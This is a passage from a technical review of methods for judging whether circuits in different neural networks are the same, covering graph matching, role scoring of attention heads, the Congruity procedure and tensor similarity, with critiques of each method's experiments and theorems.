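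The main experiment asked whether a classifier could tell from the graph how the sentences had been corrupted. In one condition, the corruption replaced one of the names, and in the other it swapped both. Each condition had 100 pairs of sentences. The researchers repeatedly resampled these to make 32 training graphs per condition, with another 32 from separate sentences for testing. They compared several ways of turning a graph into numbers:

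| What the classifier received | Accuracy (chance is 0.500) |
|---|---|
| Sign of the edge between each ordered pair of nodes ("edge slots") | 1.000 |
| Weisfeiler-Lehman subtree counts | 0.912 |
| Counts of three-node patterns | 0.760 |
| Overall shape of the graph (spectral features) | 0.500 |
| Weighted edge slots with the edges shuffled | 0.505 |
| Raw patching effects, without a graph | 1.000 |
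| Surface features of the prompt, without the network | 1.000 |

The shuffled control shows that the classifier relies on which nodes each edge connects, because the same weights are useless in the wrong places. But the last row undermines the obvious interpretation, since the two kinds of corruption leave different numbers of each name in the prompt. A classifier could separate them perfectly from those counts, without any information from inside GPT-2.

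Fernandez-Boullon and Olivieri noticed this and added a corruption that matched the name counts. The prompt-only classifier then fell to 0.550, while edge slots and subtree counts both scored 1.000, so the graphs contain information beyond the name counts. The raw patching effects still scored 1.000, so building a graph did not improve accuracy. The paper presents the graphs as a way to compress the patching results and inspect individual edges. "Compression" is a poor description of the edge-slot version, which has 14,280 coordinates, most of them zero, compared with 120 for the raw effects.

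Subtree counts were also sensitive to how the researchers drew the edges. When they used partial correlations, which remove influences that two locations share with the others, the accuracy of subtree counts on the original pair of corruptions fell from 0.912 to 0.552, while the accuracy of edge slots stayed at 0.990.

The study mainly compares conditions within one model, so it is only indirectly relevant to circuits in separately trained networks. The paper repeats the experiment on DistilGPT-2, a smaller model, where edge slots again scored 1.000 and subtree counts fell to 0.688. This is still classification within a single network, so it doesn't test whether DistilGPT-2's graphs match GPT-2's. Fernandez-Boullon and Olivieri call their experiments a controlled pilot and warn that all the graphs in the main test are resamples of two underlying conditions, so high accuracy doesn't show that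 the method generalises to other families of circuits.

### Grading edges instead of keeping or dropping them

Many of these difficulties begin before the comparison, when somebody decides which edges belong to the circuit. An edge just above the cutoff counts fully and an edge just below it counts for nothing. Sun (2025), in *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization*, avoids this by giving every edge a score:

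*c(e) = the average change in the performance measure when edge e is ablated.*

Sun calls the full set of scores a soft circuit. To compare two soft circuits, he ranks the edges of each by score and computes Spearman's correlation between the rankings, which is 1 if the order is identical. The two are "α-equivalent" if the correlation is at least α.

He tried this on addition problems in Gemma-2-2B, whose graph has over 79,000 edges. Each operand had one to eight digits, which gave 64 subtasks. He used a fast approximation to ablation to get a soft circuit for each one. With α set to 0.6, the subtasks fell into roughly five families, such as problems with two operands of equal length and problems with a longer first operand.

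These families seem to reflect something about how the model behaves. The soft circuits for problems with a longer first operand separated from those for problems with a longer second operand, and swapping the operands' lengths changed the model's accuracy, in some cases by more than 20%. If the model had properly learned that a + b equals b + a, its accuracy should not depend on which operand is longer.

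The number of families depends heavily on α. At 0.4 there is only one family, so all 64 subtasks count as the same. About 80% of the families appear as α rises from 0.58 to 0.79, and near 1 every subtask has its own. Sun also plotted the soft circuits with a method that doesn't use α and found similar groups, which is some reassurance that 0.6 was not an arbitrary choice. With soft circuits, researchers no longer have to decide which edges to keep, but they still have to decide how much correlation is enough.

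Rank correlation uses the order of the scores and ignores their size, so if most of the 79,000 edges do almost nothing, their near-random order could influence the result more than the few edges that matter. It also requires both sets of scores to cover the same edges. Subtasks within one model meet this requirement, but comparing two networks would again require a pairing.

Sun acknowledges that soft circuits don't capture algorithmic similarity, because two different sets of edges could carry out the same procedure and still get a low score. He considers this a feature for his purposes, since he prefers a model that reuses one mechanism to one that learns duplicates. But it is a serious limitation for deciding whether two networks share an algorithm.

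### Why use a tolerance at all

Researchers have good reasons to prefer approximate matching to an exact test. Repeated extraction from one network can give different circuits, so a test that fails on any difference would sometimes fail to match a network with itself. Extracted circuits are also imprecise data, and Grohe points out that looser similarity is often desirable for such data and that many applications of graph matching don't need exact isomorphism.

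An edit distance also comes with a list of edits, which I think is more useful than the number. For example, an edit might be that network B has a second head that reads the embedding and feeds the induction head, which somebody can test by ablating the second head. A failed test for exact isomorphism doesn't identify a specific difference to investigate, and neither does a Jaccard score alone.

The main weakness is that researchers have a lot of freedom in choosing costs and cutoffs. One of the cost functions that Limmer and Kriege list makes all edge edits free, so the distance between the working induction circuit and the rerouted one would be zero. Nobody would defend that choice for circuits, but more moderate choices still give different rankings of which of two changes is larger. A researcher who tries several and reports the one that makes two networks look alike learns very little.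 Choosing the costs before looking at the results would prevent this, but the chosen costs could still be wrong.

Grohe doubts that any one measure could suit most applications. He gives the example of three molecules whose graphs all look similar, although two of them are closer in the chemical properties that matter for designing fuels. He suggests that people might learn a suitable measure from data. For circuits, the relevant property is usually whether the mechanism still works. Under a measure that reflected this, a spare previous-token head would be a small difference and the loss of P → I a large one, but nobody can assign those weights without first finding out what P and I do.

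## Matching components by what they do

Role matching treats two circuits as the same if their components do the same jobs, wherever those components are in their networks. Trott also describes two circuits as doing the same thing if knocking out each one changes its model's behaviour in a similar way.

### Scoring heads and checking the scores

In a functional test, researchers score every head for some behaviour on shared inputs, keep the heads that score above a threshold, and ablate those heads to check that the behaviour depends on them. Attention is convenient to score because it consists of weights between tokens. Bali and colleagues note that this makes attention directly comparable across seeds.

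Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, use these scores among others:

| Role | What the score measures |
|---|---|
| Previous-token head | Average attention from each token to the one before it |
| Duplicate-token head | Average attention from a repeated token to its earlier occurrence |
| Induction head | Average attention from a repeated token to whatever followed its earlier occurrence |
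| Name Mover Head | How often a name would be among the head's five highest logits if the head attended only to that name |

*Temporal Dependencies in In-Context Learning* (2026) writes out the induction score. The prompt is a sequence of N = 1,000 common tokens, repeated once. If a(i, j) is the attention from token i to token j, the score is

*I = (1 / (N − 1)) × the sum of a(i, i − N + 1) for i from N + 1 to 2N − 1.*

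The current token first occurred at position i − N, so position i − N + 1 holds the token that followed it. A perfect induction head scores 1, while a head that spreads its attention evenly over all the tokens so far scores about 0.0007.

Xu (2026), in *Spectral Probe-Circuits*, instead divides a head's attention to the target by roughly what the target would receive if attention were spread evenly. Heads with a ratio of at least 50 count as part of the induction circuit. Three heads met this threshold in the one-billion-parameter version of Pythia, a family of open language models with published checkpoints from throughout training. Xu then tested the model on 2,000 sequences of random tokens that contain a pair A B once and end with A. The model predicted B in 4.05% of them. Ablating the three heads reduced this to 0.25%, while ablating three other heads from the same layers raised it to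 4.40%.

However, a single random control can be misleading. Eleven heads qualified at a lower threshold of 10, and ablating 11 random heads from the same layers raised accuracy to 36.05%. Eight more random draws gave accuracies from 0.65% to 28.30%, so at least one random set did nearly as much damage as the real circuit.

Ablation can't replace the scores either. Xu also ablated eight previous-token heads in the same model, none of them in the induction set, and induction accuracy fell to zero. This makes sense because induction heads rely on the tags that previous-token heads write. Someone with only the ablation results would put both kinds of head in the same class.

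Together, the scores and ablations provide the role labels that labelled isomorphism needs, and such labels also make chance matches rarer.

### Trott's five axes

Trott's framework borrows from neuroscience, where researchers face a similar problem because every brain is different. They group cells into types by gene expression, function, activity over time and anatomical connections, among other things, and use these types to generalise about, say, rodent brains. Trott proposes five axes along which components of different models might correspond:

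| Axis | What the components share | Example of a claim |
|---|---|---|
| Functional | The job they do | All the models studied have heads that do X |
| Developmental | When they appear in training | Heads that do X emerge after 2 billion tokens |
| Positional | Absolute or relative depth | Heads that do X sit halfway through the layers |
| Relational | How they interact with other components | Heads that do X sit in the layer right after heads that do Y |
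| Configurational | Geometry, such as a region of weight space | Heads that do X occupy the same region of weight space |

Induction heads do well on the first four. Trott doesn't know of any study that has tested them on the fifth.

Graph isomorphism covers only part of the relational axis because it compares only the edges inside two circuits. Relational claims can also be about how far apart components are and how they connect to the rest of the network. Suppose the induction head comes one layer after the previous-token head in one network and ten layers after it in another. The circuits can still be isomorphic, but the claim that induction heads are in the layer right after previous-token heads would be true only of the first network. Isomorphism also does not capture when the heads formed.

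Evidence from one axis can support evidence from another. *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient* (2024) distinguishes several types of head by how the effect of ablating them changes over training. This distinguished one of the two induction heads clearly and the other less clearly.

### Previous-token heads in 36 models

Trott tried out the developmental and positional axes on previous-token heads, which he calls 1-back heads. He used nine random seeds of Pythia at each of four sizes (14, 70, 160 and 410 million parameters), with 16 checkpoints per model. The inputs were sentences from the Natural Stories Corpus, which has ten English stories of about 1,000 words each. For head h and a sentence of n tokens, the score is

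*R(h) = (1 / (n − 1)) × the sum of A(i, i − 1) for i from 2 to n,*

where A(i, i − 1) is the attention from token i to the token before it. R(h) is therefore the average share of attention that the head gives to the previous token. To compare training histories, Trott took the highest score among all of a model's heads at each checkpoint.

Previous-token attention consistently emerged at around 1,000 training steps, or roughly 2 billion tokens, across seeds and sizes. A single smooth curve fitted to all the models, with the logarithm of the training step as its only predictor, accounted for 95% of the variation (R² = 0.95). On this curve, the onset falls between 512 and 2,000 steps. The average correlation between two models' training curves was 0.99 for seeds of the same size and 0.95 for models of different sizes.

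These numbers probably make the agreement look a little closer than it is. All the curves start low and end high, so they would correlate strongly even with moderate differences in timing. Pythia's checkpoints around the onset are also far apart, at steps 512 and 1,000, so the study couldn't distinguish an onset at step 600 from one at step 900.

Position was much less consistent. In the 14-million-parameter models, the strongest heads formed in layer 3 for some seeds and layer 4 for others. Across model sizes, previous-token attention showed some sign of peaking in the middle layers and was lower on average in later layers. Trott also tried other measures, such as the ratio of previous-token attention to attention on the current token. The timing results stayed qualitatively the same under these measures, but the position results did not.

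Larger models developed previous-token attention slightly earlier and more steeply, and reached a higher peak. All three trends were statistically significant. Trott averaged over a range of thresholds for how fast the attention had to rise, to avoid depending on one definition of "onset". The difference in peaks may partly reflect the number of heads. The largest model has 384 heads and the smallest has 24, and the highest of 384 scores will tend to exceed the highest of 24 even if the typical head is no different.

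Trott did not ablate any of these heads, and he says their attention pattern is necessary but not sufficient to establish their function. The study therefore shows when and where heads that look like previous-token heads appear, but it doesn't test their function.

### The case for matching by role

The order of heads within a layer doesn't affect role matching, because the scores don't use head numbers. Role matching also tolerates extra copies of a head. A second previous-token head gets the same label as the first, so both circuits still have the roles that induction needs. Edit distance counted this harmless extra head as a larger change than a rerouted edge that destroys induction.

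Role matching also detects that rerouted edge. The previous-token head would still pass its test, but without that head's tags the induction head could no longer find the right token, and the induction head's score would drop sharply. Removing the only previous-token head leaves a role empty, which is just as easy to detect. Adding a pass-through component doesn't affect the result if the comparison excludes components without a role.

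The other two differences from the earlier list are harder to detect. If two heads split the previous-token job evenly, each might score about half of what a single head would, and both could fall below the threshold. Reversing the sign of the induction head's output doesn't change its attention, so an attention score alone would miss the reversal. *Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026) reports a related result: a score based only on attention was worse at identifying the training examples that promote induction than one that also covered what the head writes.

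Some of the best evidence for role matching comes from tracking a single network during training. In the 160-million-parameter Pythia, Tigges and colleagues found that head 6 of layer 4 became a Name Mover Head after about 4 billion tokens and abruptly stopped being one at about 30 billion. Other heads took over such roles, and the model's performance on indirect object identification stayed about the same. Someone comparing heads by number would have concluded that the circuit had changed. Tigges and colleagues also found that larger models put more heads on the same role, a difference that role matching can accommodate but an exact test can't.

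Xu's results for different seeds are less consistent. He trained a 51-million-parameter model six times to retrieve a code word from earlier in a text, and identified a different set of heads in each run. In one run, ablating four heads in the first layer lowered accuracy from 0.84 to 0.15. In another, the heads he identified were in the last two layers, and ablating them lowered accuracy from 0.53 to 0.27.

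Ablating the four heads in the second network with the same numbers as the first run's four lowered its accuracy to 0.25, and Xu concludes that both networks use the heads with those numbers. This would be a surprising coincidence, since head numbers are arbitrary. The randomly chosen control heads in the second network came from its last two layers, so the control can't show whether ablating any four heads from the first layer would have lowered accuracy as much.

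### Thresholds, multiple jobs and broad definitions

Researchers choose the thresholds, and their choice can change the circuit. Xu's induction circuit in the one-billion-parameter Pythia has three heads at a threshold of 50, six heads at 30, and eleven heads at a threshold of 10. He took the threshold of 50 from a smaller Pythia model and later found that the best value differs between models.

Tigges and colleagues required a score above 10% for Name Mover Heads but only an above-average score for induction and duplicate-token heads. They concede that such thresholds "can be arbitrary", but argue that using the same ones at every checkpoint still shows how much a model changes. That seems fair for tracking one model over time, but it is a weaker defence of a claim that two models share a role, because heads in both will pass a low enough threshold.

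A high score also doesn't guarantee that the network depends on the head. *Reading Without a Reader* (2026) reports top induction scores between 0.869 and 0.978 in eight small models, against about 0.011 expected by chance. Ablating the top head clearly affected copying in three of them, but the effect was weak or non-significant in the GPT-2 family.

In *Induction Signatures Are Not Enough*, Sabry and Belz (2025) added snippets of repeated random tokens to the training data of some models. This raised those models' induction scores. They then ablated the top 2% of induction heads in each layer and tested how well the models learned from examples in the prompt. Performance dropped most, in relative terms, in models trained only on natural text, so the extra induction activity did not make the other models more dependent on those heads.

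Ablation can mislead in the opposite direction when other heads compensate. In *The Communication Map of a Transformer* (2026), ablating the five highest-scoring induction heads removed from 3.6% to 63.7% of the benefit a model got from repeated text. The figures were lowest in GPT-2 medium and large, which the paper attributes to compensation. A small effect could therefore mean that a head doesn't do the job, or that it does but other heads can take over.

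For a more complex task, researchers may score the wrong behaviour. In *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure*, Xu (2026) searched Pythia-1B for heads that attend to the right name in indirect object identification, as Name Mover Heads do. Ablating the top five raised accuracy by 7 percentage points, while ablating random heads raised it by 2.7 on average. Xu calls the name-attending heads "correlates" of the task. Ablating previous-token heads lowered accuracy by 82 points, but models from other families relied on different kinds of head.

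A single label poorly describes a head with several functions. Head 14 of layer 11 in the 410-million-parameter Pythia attends mainly to the first token, with a ratio of 287, but its induction ratio is 124, and ablating that head alone halves induction accuracy. Labeling each head only by its highest score would leave this one out of the induction circuit. Feucht and colleagues likewise found a few heads in each model that seem to do both token and concept induction. Allowing several labels per head avoids such omissions, but it also gives each head more possible matches in the other network.

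Defining a role broadly makes matches easy to find. A head that spreads its attention evenly over the current and earlier tokens would get a previous-token score of about 0.14 on a 20-token sentence, around 200 times its score on the induction test above. Trott chose previous-token heads partly because he expected to find them in almost any model, so finding them in all 36 is weak evidence that more specialised roles recur.

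### Trott's replies to objections

Trott responds to the objection that his case is too easy by saying he chose an easy one deliberately. He argues that if researchers can't establish any correspondence for a simple head across seeds of one model, they have little hope of finding one for anything harder. He presents the study as a lower bound on how tractable the problem is.

Another objection is that interpretability only needs to explain individual models. Trott agrees that generalisation wouldn't matter in that case, but points out that researchers do claim to be looking for universal circuits. A further objection is that automated tools might make it easy to analyse each new model from scratch. Trott replies that people would still need a vocabulary for describing how the models are alike and how they differ, and that having such a theory is itself a sign of scientific progress.

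He accepts that most models come without alternative seeds or training checkpoints, and adds that the available models aren't a representative sample of possible ones. Pythia and OLMo 2 make some of this work possible, and a study of position doesn't need checkpoints.

The most important objection for comparing circuits is that the functional axis is enough by itself. Trott mostly agrees, saying that shared function is probably the only strictly necessary condition for two circuits to implement the same function. The other axes add detail, and agreement on them should increase confidence that a match is real. But he doesn't require that agreement, because different systems often perform the same computation in different ways, as in evolution.

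## Matching the algorithm or function whatever the wiring

Functional matching ignores the wiring and requires either the same function or the same algorithm. Two networks compute the same function if they give the same output for every input. They use the same algorithm only if they also compute that output in the same steps.

One way to check whether ten whole numbers, each from 1 to 10, are a permutation of 1 to 10 is to sort them and see whether the result reads 1, 2, 3 and so on. Another is to look for duplicates without sorting, because ten whole numbers in this range with no duplicates must include each number once. The two methods always give the same answer, so comparing outputs can't distinguish them, but an explanation of one would be wrong about the other.

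Two methods from 2026 set wiring aside. Interpretive equivalence is an attempt to compare algorithms, while tensor similarity compares functions.

### Interpretive equivalence

In *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, Alan Sun and Mariya Toneva try to determine whether two networks use the same algorithm without first working out what that algorithm is. This could save a lot of work, because researchers could study a small model instead of a large one if both use the same algorithm.

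They call the algorithm an interpretation and define it as a small causal model, meaning a set of variables with rules for how each depends on the others. A circuit implements an interpretation if its components map onto these variables in a way that respects interventions, which means that changing a component and then translating the result must give the same answer as translating first and then changing the corresponding variable. Two interpretations are equivalent if every circuit that implements one also implements the other.

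For induction, the interpretation might be "find the earlier occurrence of the current token and copy what followed it". The usual induction circuit implements this, and so does a circuit that finds the token to copy by arithmetic on positions. If the interpretation also specifies that an earlier step tags each token with its predecessor, only the usual circuit implements it. Whether the two circuits match therefore depends on how detailed the interpretation is.

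Sun and Toneva prove that researchers have to fix a level of detail for "same algorithm" to mean more than "same function". If two networks only have to share an interpretation at some level, any two with the same outputs qualify, because "the input determines the output" is a valid interpretation of both. A third network could also run both circuits side by side and average their answers, and each original circuit would then be a valid simplification of it.

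### How Congruity works

Nobody can list every implementation of an unknown algorithm, so Sun and Toneva's procedure, Congruity, uses a sample:

1. For each network, find components that don't affect the behaviour and change their outputs. The result is a variant that should still use the same algorithm, since the changed components weren't part of it. Each round uses two variants of each network.
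2. Run the variants on the same inputs and record their activations.
3. Check whether a variant of network 1 is at least as close to its sibling as to a variant of network 2. If so, add 1 to a running total, s.
4. Do the same for network 2, comparing one of its variants with its sibling and with a variant of network 1.
5. After n rounds, compute the score:

*Congruity = 1 − |s/n − 1|.*

If H₁ and H₂ are the activations of two variants across all their layers, the distance between them is

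*d(H₁, H₂) = the larger of min ‖A·H₁ − H₂‖ and min ‖H₁ − B·H₂‖,*

where A and B range over linear maps that don't lengthen any vector. The distance is therefore small only if each set of activations is a good linear predictor of the other. Linear maps can reorder and rotate activations, so the arbitrary numbering of components has no effect.

One hundred rounds give 200 comparisons. If the networks use the same algorithm, a variant's sibling should be closer about half the time, which gives s = 100 and a score of 1. If the sibling is closer in 150 comparisons, the score is 0.5, and if it is always closer, the score is 0. In their conference slides, Sun and Toneva describe the intuition as perturbing one network until it "looks like" the other.

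The formula is flawed because adding the two counts can hide a clear difference. Suppose network 1's variants are nearly identical, while network 2's variants are scattered around them in perpendicular directions. Network 1's variants are then always closer to one another than to network 2's, but network 2's variants are also closer to network 1's than to one another. In each round, one comparison adds 1 and the other adds 0, so the score is a perfect 1 even though the two sets are easy to tell apart. Reporting the two counts separately would reveal the difference.

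### Tests on known algorithms

Sun and Toneva first tested Congruity on the permutation task, because they could write the algorithms themselves. Four of their six algorithms begin by sorting the list. One then checks that odd and even numbers alternate. Another sorts in descending order, adds each number's position to it and checks that all the sums are equal. The other two algorithms rely on counting or finding duplicates. One replaces each number with the count of smaller numbers in the list and looks for repeats.

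They compiled each algorithm into a transformer and trained 100 variants of it, using a method that constrains them to keep the same algorithm. The variants had two to six layers and two to eight attention heads, and all 600 were at least 96% accurate.

Congruity was high between variants of the same algorithm and low between variants of different ones. It averaged 0.43 within the sorting group and 0.01 between the two groups. The sorting algorithms share a first step, so Sun and Toneva suggest that congruity could measure degrees of similarity.

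The 0.43 may overstate how similar the sorting algorithms are. Sun and Toneva describe it as the average over a four-by-four square, which seems to include each algorithm's comparison with itself. If those four self-comparisons scored close to 1, the average between different sorting algorithms would be about 0.24.

This test also skips the first step of the procedure, because its variants came from training instead of from changes to unimportant components. The training method deliberately aligned the variants' internal workings with the compiled program. The results show that the distances can separate algorithms under these favourable conditions, but networks not trained to match a program may be harder to separate.

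### Tests on language models

The next test used indirect object identification in GPT-2 and Pythia models with 85 million to 2.9 billion parameters. Sun and Toneva could check their results against earlier circuit studies, which had concluded that the GPT-2 models share one circuit for this task and the Pythia models share another.

Sun and Toneva made ten variants of each model by replacing the outputs of heads outside the circuit with what those heads produce when the two names in the sentence are swapped. They then compared activations on 200 sentences. The average congruity was 0.73 within one family and 0.92 within the other, but only 0.13 between families. Scores were higher for two of the cross-family pairs, Pythia-160M with GPT-2 medium and Pythia-410M with GPT-2 small. Sun and Toneva can't explain these exceptions, but suggest that the models' Name Mover Heads may have something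 in common.

They conclude that Pythia-2.8B and Pythia-160M are equivalent on this task, so studying the smaller one would be enough. The evidence is weaker than it looks, because models in the same family also share their training data, tokenizer and basic design, any of which could make their activations similar even if they used different algorithms. A more convincing test would include two models from the same family that use different algorithms, or models from different families that use the same one.

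The high scores within families are also a little surprising. A patched variant keeps all of the original model's weights, so one would expect it to be closer to its sibling than to any separately trained model, which would push the score toward 0. Separate counts for the two models would also show whether the variants really mix or whether one model's variants are just more scattered.

Sun and Toneva also compared tasks within GPT-2. In the simple task, the model sees examples such as "tree: noun" and "run: verb" and has to label another word. They compared the components it uses for this with its activations as it predicted the text of 100 web sentences. Congruity was 0.48 across all tokens and about the same for articles and prepositions, whose prediction depends on meaning as well as grammar. It was significantly higher, with a medium effect size, for closing brackets and quotation marks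 and for sentence-ending punctuation. The difference was small for other punctuation and for opening brackets.

This pattern fits the idea that GPT-2 uses grammatical knowledge to decide where a sentence ends. But the baseline of 0.48 is higher than the 0.43 for algorithms that all begin by sorting. Few people would say that labelling parts of speech and predicting arbitrary words are more alike than two ways of checking a sorted list, so congruity scores seem meaningful only when compared with others from the same setup.

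### What the theorems guarantee

Sun and Toneva also prove results that connect similar activations to similar interpretations. They define the distance between two interpretations, D, as the furthest that any implementation of one is from the nearest implementation of the other. Their first result is an upper limit:

*D ≤ κ₁ + κ₂ + 2ω + d + δ₁ + δ₂ + Δ.*

Here d is the distance between the two networks' activations, as above. The κ terms measure how widely the implementations of each interpretation vary, and Δ bounds the difference between the networks' outputs. Each δ bounds the error when a linear map predicts the output from any one layer of a network, or that layer from the output. The error in recovering the relevant parts of the circuit from the activations is ω. So if two networks have similar activations and outputs, and the implementations of each interpretation vary little, their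 interpretations can't be far apart.

The second result is a lower limit:

*D ≥ (d − δ₁ − δ₂ − Δ) / (L + 1),*

where L limits how much a small change in the circuit can change the activations. This is supposed to guarantee that networks with very different activations have different interpretations.

Both results assume that L is finite, that the distance between circuits depends only on a fixed set of measurable quantities, and that the first network's architecture could also implement the second network's interpretation. A third result connects these distances to Congruity and implies that, when the interpretations differ, siblings will usually be closer, unless the variants of one network vary widely or some variants of the two networks happen to have similar activations.

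The lower limit on D is uninformative. A lemma in the paper's appendix proves, from the same assumptions, that d is never greater than δ₁ + δ₂ + Δ. The numerator is therefore never positive, so the lower limit is always zero or negative, and any distance satisfies it.

If a linear map can accurately predict every layer from the output, then two networks with the same outputs must have similar activations, even if one sorts and the other counts. Congruity separated the sorting and counting networks in the experiment, so the δ terms must have been large there, and the theorems guarantee very little when they are. For now, the case for Congruity rests on the experiments.

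### Knowing which components are unimportant

Making variants requires knowing which components can change without affecting the algorithm. This looks circular, because finding a circuit is one of the resource-intensive steps the method was meant to avoid.

Sun and Toneva reply that Congruity needs only a set of individually unimportant components, not a complete or minimal circuit, and that existing scoring methods such as attribution patching can find these components quickly. This is a fair answer to the concern about computation, but components that are unimportant individually can be important together. If two heads do the same job, removing either one changes little, so both could be included in the set, and a variant that changes both would no longer use the same algorithm. GPT-2 small's backup heads show that this is a practical concern. Checking that each variant still performs the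 task would catch some of these cases, though a variant might pass by using a different mechanism.

Another objection is that if nobody has interpreted the networks, nobody knows which level of detail Congruity is comparing. Sun and Toneva answer that the interventions determine the level. Anything the experimenter allows to vary is an implementation detail, and anything held fixed is part of the algorithm. This is consistent with their definition, but it means two researchers who change different components may be testing different claims. Sun and Toneva also acknowledge that finding two networks equivalent doesn't reveal what their shared algorithm is.

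### Tensor similarity

Nissen Gonzalez, Albuquerque and colleagues (2026), in *When Are Two Networks the Same?*, compare whole functions using only the networks' weights. They argue that a good measure should meet three criteria:

- **Dataset independence.** The score should depend on the networks and not on which inputs somebody happened to test. Comparing outputs on a dataset fails this criterion and can miss a backdoor, which is a hidden behaviour that only a particular trigger sets off.
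- **Symmetry invariance.** Changes to the weights that leave the function the same should leave the score the same. Comparing weight matrices directly fails here, because reordering the neurons changes the matrices.
- **Tractable scalability.** Computing the score should remain practical for large networks.

They don't think that any measure can practically meet all three for today's standard networks, so they change the network. Their method works on multilinear models, which multiply signals together where ordinary networks apply functions such as ReLU or softmax. The basic building block is a bilinear layer:

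*f(x) = D((Lx) ⊙ (Rx)).*

L, R and D are weight matrices, x is the input with a constant 1 added, and ⊙ multiplies two vectors element by element. Each output is then a polynomial of degree 2 in the inputs. Its coefficients fit in a three-dimensional table of numbers, or tensor, with one entry for each output k and each pair of inputs i and j:

*T(k, i, j) = the sum over hidden units h of D(k, h) × L(h, i) × R(h, j).*

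Stacking layers gives polynomials of higher degree and larger tensors. To compare two networks with tensors A and B, Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues use a generalised cosine similarity:

*sim(A, B) = ⟨A, B⟩ / (‖A‖ × ‖B‖).*

The inner product ⟨A, B⟩ multiplies corresponding entries and adds the results, with a weighting M that determines which differences count. The score runs from −1 to 1.

### Why the tensor has to be symmetric

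Without the right weighting, this score would still depend on irrelevant details. Suppose two networks both compute 4x₁x₂. Each network's tensor has an entry for the pair (1, 2) and another for (2, 1), and both entries multiply x₁x₂, so only their sum matters. If the entries are 4 and 0 in one network and 0 and 4 in the other, the plain cosine similarity of their tensors is 0, even though the networks compute the same function.

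Symmetrisation fixes this by replacing each entry with the average over all orderings of its inputs. Both networks then have entries of 2 and 2, and the similarity is 1. Every polynomial of a given degree corresponds to exactly one symmetric tensor, so nothing that affects the output is lost. This leads to the central guarantee:

*sim(A, B) = 1 if and only if f_A = λ·f_B for some λ > 0.*

A perfect score therefore means that the functions are proportional, but not necessarily equal, on every possible input. If one language model's logits are always twice another's, the score is 1 and both models rank the next tokens in the same order, but the first model's predictions are more confident.

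For their experiments, Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues use a version of M that makes the inner product equal to the average agreement between the two networks' outputs on random inputs from a Gaussian (bell-curve) distribution. They can compute this average exactly from the weights, without any data. Using a Gaussian still involves an assumption about which inputs matter, and few Gaussian inputs resemble real text or photographs. They see the broad range of inputs as an advantage, because claims about mechanisms should hold outside the training data.

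They also checked how well the score tracks agreement on other kinds of input, using small networks that had to find the second-highest of four numbers. The correlation was above 0.9 for eight of nine input distributions, but only 0.61 for the ninth, in which the last number was always −10. With that number fixed, many weights had no effect on the answer but still affected the tensor.

### Grokking, forgetting and a hidden backdoor

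In grokking, a network first memorises its training examples and only much later begins to get new ones right. Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues trained a single bilinear layer on addition modulo 113 and compared checkpoints throughout training. The checkpoints fell into three groups by similarity, corresponding to the initial network, the memorising network and the final solution. The network kept reorganising after its accuracy on new examples had jumped to 100%, and the frequencies it uses to represent numbers settled only near the end of training.

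For the backdoor test, they trained a one-layer network to recognise house-number digits, then added a small black diamond to 10% of the training images and labelled those images "9". The backdoor worked 96% of the time, while accuracy on ordinary test images was still 81%. To measure how clearly each method separated checkpoints before and after the change, they subtracted the average similarity between the two groups from the average within them:

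| What they compared | Separation |
|---|---|
| Outputs on ordinary images | 0.09 |
| Outputs on images with the trigger | 0.62 |
| Weight matrices | 0.15 |
| Tensors | 0.24 |
| The part of the tensor for digit 9 | 0.43 |

Comparing outputs works best if the investigator already knows the trigger. Otherwise, tensor similarity gives the clearest signal, especially when restricted to the affected digit. The investigator wouldn't know which digit that is, but could check all ten. The larger problem is that the method needs a clean checkpoint for comparison, and a low score shows only that something changed. Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues say their experiments are better at detecting changes than at finding the components responsible.

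They also taught the network digits in stages, then removed 9 from the training data and later restored it. After the removal, the digit-9 part of the tensor again resembled its state before the network learned 9. They then took a second network with a different random seed and calculated how its tensor changed when it learned 9. Similarity to that change rose and fell in the first network in much the same pattern. So the tensor for "learning 9" was recognisable across two training runs, at least for one-layer networks with the same architecture.

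The largest test used 101 checkpoints of a two-layer attention-only language model with about 2.9 million parameters. Tensor similarity showed several distinct stages of training, while the other measures mostly separated the earliest checkpoints from the rest. The paper doesn't identify what changed between these stages.

### Multilinear models and deeper networks

The restriction to multilinear models rules out GPT-2, Pythia and most of the networks people want to understand. Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues call this their main limitation, but argue that multilinear models can perform comparably to standard ones and would be useful test beds for interpretability even without wide adoption. The second argument seems stronger for now, since a two-layer model of this size provides little evidence about performance at scale.

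The guarantee is also weaker for deeper networks. Symmetrising the complete tensor of a deep network would take too much computation, so the method symmetrises each layer separately. For example, if one two-layer network computes (x₁x₂)(x₃x₄) and another computes (x₁x₃)(x₂x₄), their outputs are always equal because both multiply the same four numbers. But their first layers form different products, and applying the paper's layer-by-layer calculation gives a similarity of 0. A low score therefore doesn't show that two deep networks compute different functions, although a score of 1 still means that their functions are proportional.

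### Equal functions with different algorithms

For a single layer, two networks can have a tensor similarity of 1 even if they compute the same output through different intermediate steps. The score therefore verifies something narrower than Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues describe, which is that the networks "execute identical internal logic". One network could compute x₁² − x₂² by squaring each input and subtracting, which takes two hidden units. Another could multiply (x₁ − x₂) by (x₁ + x₂), which takes one. Their tensors are identical after symmetrisation, so the score is 1, although the first network never calculates a sum or difference of its inputs and the second never squares either input by itself.

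This is deliberate, because under their symmetry criterion it should make no difference whether a mechanism occupies one neuron or is spread over many. They acknowledge that whether two systems are really the same is partly a philosophical question, but their answer is good enough for many purposes. For example, if two networks agree on every input, they have the same backdoors or none, and comparing them on a dataset can't establish that.

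But a researcher who says that two networks contain the same circuit usually means that an explanation of one also applies to the other. In the single-layer example, an explanation of the second network would describe a hidden unit that the first doesn't have. Networks that compute the same function can also respond differently to edits. Ablating the second network's unit would remove the whole answer, while ablating either of the first network's units would leave a square.

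Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues propose applying tensor similarity to individual paths through a network, which could help compare intermediate steps. If each step in one network computed the same function as a step in the other, that would be good evidence that the networks share an algorithm. But someone would first have to decide which steps correspond, which brings back the problem of pairing components.

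## When small circuits match by chance

A match between two circuits is evidence of a shared mechanism only if unrelated circuits would rarely match. Small circuits often match by chance, because a handful of nodes can be wired in only a few ways and a large network has many places where a given pattern could occur.

### Few possible shapes

Take circuits with two attention heads in different layers, where each head is on some route from the embedding to the output and no edge runs straight from the embedding to the output. Only five wirings are possible:

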